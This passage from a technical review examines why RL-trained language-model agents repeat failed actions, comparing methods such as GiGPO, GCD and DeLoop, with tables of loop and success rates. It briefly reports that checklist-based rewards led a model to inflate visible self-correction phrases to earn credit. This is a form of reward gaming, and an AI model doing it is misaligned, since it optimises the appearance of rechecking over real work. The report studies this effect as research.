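where $q$ is the probability of the repeat and $r$ the risk of failure that it adds. For a harmless repeat with a probability of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.1, this is −0.024. If the repeat had become likely through chance drift, the penalty now pushes it down. If gradient coupling was adding a push of 0.003, the total is still −0.021. If the agent was copying from its history, the penalty discourages that too. Repetition would fall in every case, so the fall would not tell us which explanation was right.

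We learn more when two versions of a method differ in only one respect, such as whether a penalty applies to a single step or to the whole run.

### Comparing actions taken in the same state

GiGPO addresses the problem that GRPO gives every action in a run the same credit. It keeps GRPO's comparison between whole runs and adds a comparison between individual actions. As *State2State* explains, the software collects several attempts at a task, looks for states that occur more than once, and groups the actions that the agent took from each of these "anchor states". The advantage of an action is then

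$$A = A^E + \omega A^S$$

where $A^E$ is the advantage of the whole run, $A^S$ compares the action with others in its group, and $\omega$ sets the weight of that comparison. Feng and colleagues reuse existing attempts because generating new ones from every state would take too much computation.

Suppose three attempts find drawer 1 empty and all three succeed. Two go straight to drawer 3 and finish in 5 actions, while the third reopens drawer 1 first and needs 6. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero because they earned the same reward. So does GiGPO if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. But if each step of delay reduces the reward by 5%, leaving the drawer has a value of 0.95⁴, or 0.81, and reopening it has a value of 0.95⁵, or 0.77. GiGPO then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which gives leaving an advantage of +0.71 and reopening an advantage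 of −1.41, so it can discourage a repeat that only wastes a step.

The result depends on how the software decides whether two states are the same. According to *TAPO* (2026), GiGPO groups steps with the same observation. In ALFWorld, "Nothing happens" follows every failed action, so this rule could group an agent that tried to reopen a drawer with one that tried to take a missing pencil from the desk. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) defines the groups more generally, through a function that identifies equivalent states. If that function included the agent's location and past actions, it would separate these two cases but find fewer matches.

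*Gradient Coupling* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared GiGPO with GRPO after the same kind of cold start and found that GiGPO improved task success. On ALFWorld task types absent from training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 79.8% of the time with GiGPO and 69.7% with GRPO. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rates were 91.4% and 85.1%. These figures don't show whether repetition fell, and the GiGPO agent in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* still often repeated failed actions word for word.

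In RLVMR, a method by Zhang and colleagues, the agent tags its reasoning as planning, exploration or reflection, and earns extra rule-based rewards for tagged steps that help with the task. Zhang and colleagues report fewer redundant actions, but this does not show what causes the repetition, because a reward for exploring gives the agent a reason to leave the empty drawer, whatever made it stay there. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, RLVMR reached 72.6% and 86.7% on the same new task types, a smaller improvement over GRPO than GiGPO's.

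### Scoring written reasoning step by step

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares scoring a whole answer once with scoring its steps separately. The experiments used written solutions to mathematics problems, so the results concern repeated text, not repeated actions.

A language-model judge checks each solution against a list of criteria for that problem. An older method, Rubrics as Rewards, adds up its judgments into one score for the whole solution. Xie and colleagues instead assign each criterion to the step it concerns. They compare the score for step 3, for example, with the scores for step 3 in other attempts, and add the result to the outcome advantage for that step's tokens only.

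They count a solution as looping if it has more than 20 self-correction phrases, returns to "Step 1", repeats a step heading, or has more than 10% duplicate paragraphs. The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B on 960 solutions to competition problems.

| Training | Looping solutions | Accuracy when looping | Accuracy when not looping | Self-correction phrases per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
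| None | 56.8% | 25.9% | 16.1% | 0.9 |
| One checklist score per solution | 48.1% | 24.2% | 53.4% | 25.4 |
| Separate checklist scores per step | 26.5% | 42.5% | 52.8% | 14.8 |

Training with separate scores gave a loop rate of 26.5%, compared with 48.1% for training with a checklist score. The untrained model looped more often than either. Xie and colleagues don't report a loop rate for training on correct answers alone, so the comparison can't show that outcome reward causes looping.

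Training also changed the type of looping. The untrained model's solutions averaged 0.9 self-correction phrases, so at most about 4% of them can have contained more than 20. Nearly all its loops therefore involved repeated headings or paragraphs. Training with one checklist score raised the average to 25.4. Xie and colleagues attribute this increase to the checklists, which gave credit for visible rechecking and so encouraged more of it.

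They also measured how often a single reward based on the outcome would assign the wrong credit to individual steps. Among 1,000 solutions from the untrained model, 18.2% of the steps in correct solutions were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in incorrect solutions were right. Wrong credit is therefore common within individual solutions, at least in mathematics, but these percentages don't show that training reinforces mistakes on average.

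### Teaching the agent to judge actions

If gradient coupling causes repetition, teaching the model to represent good and bad actions more distinctly should reduce it. Liu and colleagues try this with generative classification disentanglement (GCD). Alongside ordinary GRPO training, they show the agent a situation and an action, and ask it several times whether the action was good. GRPO reinforces the correct answers, using a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 otherwise. An agent that learns when opening something is useful and when it is not may then form less similar hidden states for the two cases, so an update to one affects the other less.

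The table gives success rates on new types of task, first without GCD and then with it.

| Training method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | ScienceWorld, 1.5B | ScienceWorld, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 69.7% → 81.5% | 85.1% → 89.8% | 37.5% → 46.1% | 41.4% → 46.1% |
| GiGPO | 79.8% → 83.9% | 91.4% → 92.4% | 41.4% → 47.6% | 47.6% → 51.3% |
| RLVMR | 72.6% → 78.1% | 86.7% → 92.3% | 40.4% → 42.9% | 42.9% → 48.4% |

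Success rose in all 12 comparisons. The first version of the paper also reports that GCD widened the gap between how much samples of the same quality influence each other and how much good and bad samples influence each other, but it doesn't report how GCD affected repetition. The revised version reports that GCD reduced repeated and looped actions. It doesn't report repetition consistency, so we don't know whether the remaining repeats became less consistent.

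The reduction in repeats is also weak evidence for gradient coupling, because one of GCD's labelling rules directly targets repeats. It marks an action as bad if the observation before it appears again later in the run, since this suggests the agent has returned to an earlier state. Other labels come from DeepSeek-V3, and Liu and colleagues keep these only if at least four of its five judgments agree.

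An experiment with Qwen2.5-3B helps separate the effect of judging actions from the effect of extra training in general. The success rates below are for new types of task.

| Addition to cold start and GRPO | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 28.4% |
| 100 examples of predicting what an action will do | 53.8% | 31.7% |
| 100 examples of judging actions | 56.7% | 33.3% |
| The same judging examples, plus judging during reinforcement learning | 63.5% | 37.9% |

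Judging helped more than predicting, but the prediction examples alone produced about a quarter of the full gain in ALFWorld and a third in ScienceWorld, so part of the benefit may come from learning more about the environment. In the first version's ablation, GCD also summarizes the agent's criticisms of its own actions and adds the summary to the agent's prompt as advice, which could separately improve success.

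Some of GCD's advantage also comes from longer training time. For the smaller ALFWorld agent, GCD increased training time from 14.3 to 18.5 hours, so 150 epochs of GCD should take about as long as 200 epochs of GRPO. At those points, the agent succeeded on 72.5% of the new task types with GCD and 69.7% with GRPO. Most of the 11.8-point difference in the first table therefore appeared in the last 50 epochs of GCD training.

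Liu and colleagues also tested a remedy, based on the work of Deng and colleagues, that weakens the penalties on the tokens that contribute most to coupling. On new ALFWorld tasks of familiar types, it lowered success from 85.9% to 82.7% for the smaller model and from 91.7% to 89.4% for the larger one. Coupling could still cause mistakes, because those tokens often express the agent's plan in ALFWorld, and weakening their penalties also makes a bad plan harder to correct.

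### Learning from the agent's own loops

DeLoop trains directly against repetition. Chen and colleagues search an agent's runs for looping actions and pair each one with the first later action that is neither a loop nor the same call. In the server-counting example, training should discourage the repeated search and encourage the later action that marked the server as visited. Training treats both as possible next steps from the history just before the repeated search.

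Chen and colleagues train on these pairs with DPO, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the history, $y^+$ the escape and $y^-$ the looping action. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the escape becomes more likely relative to the looping action. The method requires no information about whether a run succeeded, and 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs came from failed runs.

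The table shows the results in CodeGym when the software summarized older history, before and after DeLoop.

| Model | Loop rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% |

The looping action is an essential part of the pair, and the choice of escape also matters. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to imitate only the escapes, the loop rate was still 37.7%. When they kept the looping actions but replaced each escape with a random action from the agent's history, the loop rate was 41.9%. In a separate test, the loop rate was slightly higher after training on pairs of random actions from the agent's runs.

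DeLoop also provides some evidence that good and bad actions are coupled. Chen and colleagues trained another version with an added term that directly raises the probability of the escape. The table gives average log-probabilities from the training logs.

| Training | Escape | Looping action |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −44.0 → −51.1 | −40.6 → −132.6 |
| DPO with the added term | −43.6 → −3.1 | −40.4 → −28.7 |

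With the added term, the looping action became more likely even though the DPO part of the loss was pushing it down. The loop rate was 27.0%, compared with 6.1% for ordinary DPO. We would expect this if reinforcing a good action also strengthens a bad one. But both actions started with very low probabilities, so much of the rise could come from the model learning a format that they share. The test also compares two actions in the same situation, whereas Liu and colleagues mainly consider actions in different situations.

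### Penalties on steps and on whole runs

Chen and colleagues also tried other kinds of training on Qwen3-8B. These are the results in the same CodeGym setting.

| Training | Loop rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| GRPO with one loop-based reward per run | 47.3% | 25.3% |
| Imitation of successful runs | 42.7% | 21.3% |
| DPO on pairs ranked by task outcome | 34.7% | 25.7% |
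| GRPO with a penalty on each looping action | 15.0% | 24.7% |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% |

Both GRPO methods in the table use information about loops, but one applies it to whole runs and the other to individual looping actions. When the reward covers the whole run, a later repeat also lowers the credit given to the agent's first, useful search. Penalizing each looping action reduced loops much more, which supports the view that imprecise credit makes repetition harder to remove. The result doesn't show that imprecise credit caused the repetition, because Qwen3-8B was already looping before this training.

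Training on pairs ranked by task outcome reduced looping, even though the ranking used no rule about loops. The rejected action in each pair was a random step from a failed run, and failed runs contain more repeated actions. This result fits the claim by Liu and colleagues that outcome information should discourage flawed actions on average. Chen and colleagues did not run GRPO with outcome reward, so the result is only indirect evidence about that method.

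The researchers expected GRPO to learn little from task success because few groups of attempts would contain different rewards. When they rewarded the agent only for exactly matching a known correct action, 2.7% of groups contained different rewards, and the loop rate was 52.7%. Giving credit for partial matches raised the share of such groups to 5.3% and lowered the loop rate to 49.3%. Also making the attempts more varied raised the share to 20.5% and lowered the loop rate to 32.7%. These results support the idea that repetition persists partly because many groups provide no learning signal, although more varied attempts could also reduce loops by helping the agent discover alternatives.

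A blocker does not change the model, so Qwen3-8B kept proposing repeat calls about as often as before. Reminding the agent when it seemed stuck did not help either, as 58.7% of runs still contained a loop. DeLoop lowered the share of tasks in which the model proposed a repeat call from 69.8% to 13.6%. A blocker may still be useful as a safeguard. When Chen and colleagues combined it with DeLoop, the agent ran a repeated call in only 1.3% of tasks.

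Success hardly changed across most of these methods, despite large differences in looping. But when Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on pairs from other environments, its success rate rose from 25.1% to 31.3% even though its CodeGym loop rate was still 55.3%. A rise in success after training against loops therefore doesn't by itself show that the loops had been causing failures.

### Fewer loops or shorter runs

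DeLoop reduced Qwen3-8B's average run from 15.0 steps to 4.7, and shorter runs have fewer chances to contain a loop. In the untrained agent's runs, 4.1% of the first five steps were looping actions. If that agent had stopped after five steps, at most about 21% of its runs would have contained a loop. Early stopping could therefore account for much of the fall in the share of runs with a loop, from 57.3% to 6.1%, but not all of it.

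Chen and colleagues checked this by comparing runs of similar length. Among runs of 6 to 10 steps, the loop rate fell from 33.2% before training to 13.1% afterwards. Among runs of 11 to 20 steps, it fell from 69.1% to 29.2%. These comparisons are imperfect because training changes which tasks lead to long runs, but they suggest that the agent also became less likely to repeat itself at a given point in a run.

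They then looked at what the agent did at 250 points where it had previously looped. The table gives its choices at temperature zero.

| Next action | Before training | DeLoop | GRPO with a penalty on each looping action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same looping action | 15.6% | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| The recorded escape | 20.8% | 19.2% | 18.8% |
| Finish and submit an answer | 3.6% | 24.0% | 26.0% |

Both methods reduced repetition, but they did not make the agent more likely to take the recorded action that had ended the loop. Instead, the agent submitted an answer far more often. This resembles the squeezing effect, in which probability taken from one action goes to others.

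Stopping early was often harmless. On 164 of the 300 tasks, DeLoop answered within four steps on average. The trained and untrained agents both succeeded in 30.1% of runs on these tasks, but the trained agent took 2.7 steps and the untrained one took 13.0.

Pushing harder against loops can reduce success, however. With a higher learning rate, DeLoop lowered the loop rate to 0.7%, but the average run had only 1.6 steps and success fell to 19.3%. Chen and colleagues describe the underlying limit with the inequality

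$$\mathbb{E}[W] \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

where $W$ is the number of working actions after the software first summarizes the history, $\varepsilon$ is the allowed average number of looping actions per run, and $\delta$ is the smallest chance that any of those actions is a loop, given what the agent can see. If that chance is at least 5% and the agent may make only 0.1 looping actions per run, it can take at most two working actions on average. To act more without looping more, it has to get better at recognising what it has already done.

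### Useful retries

Training against repetition can also discourage useful retries. Chen and colleagues tested this at points where an earlier identical call had returned a different result. DeLoop lowered the probability of retrying there from 51.7% to 36.1%. At points where repeating was useless, the probability fell from 16.5% to 8.3%. The trained agent was still more likely to repeat a call where a retry might help, but it had become less likely to do so in both cases.

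The same trade-off appears over whole runs, where training removed nearly all the useless repeated calls but also most of those that returned new information. Estimated from the reported step counts, useless repeats fell from about 3.7 per run to 0.1, and informative repeats fell from about 1.6 to 0.3. The informative share of repeats rose from 29.9% to 69.8%, but the agent made far fewer calls overall. Success did not fall, so many of the lost informative repeats may not have been necessary for these tasks.

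After training with DeLoop, the agent was also less likely to choose some calls that it had not yet made. Just before the first attempt at a call that was later repeated, the untrained agent chose that call in 73.7% of samples and the trained agent in 61.4%. When the prompt included a note that the agent had proposed the call but not run it, the difference was much larger, at 73.9% and 41.0%. DeLoop seems to have taught the agent, in part, to avoid calls mentioned in its prompt, even when it had no result from them.

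The exact-match rule can also mistake useful checks for loops when the environment changes on its own. Suppose an agent checks three times whether a file has finished downloading and gets "not ready" twice, then "ready". The rule would count the second check as a loop because both the call and the result were repeated, even though the agent was right to check again. Penalizing that check could teach the agent to give up before the download finishes. This risk is greater in ScienceWorld, where processes such as heating take time, than in ALFWorld.
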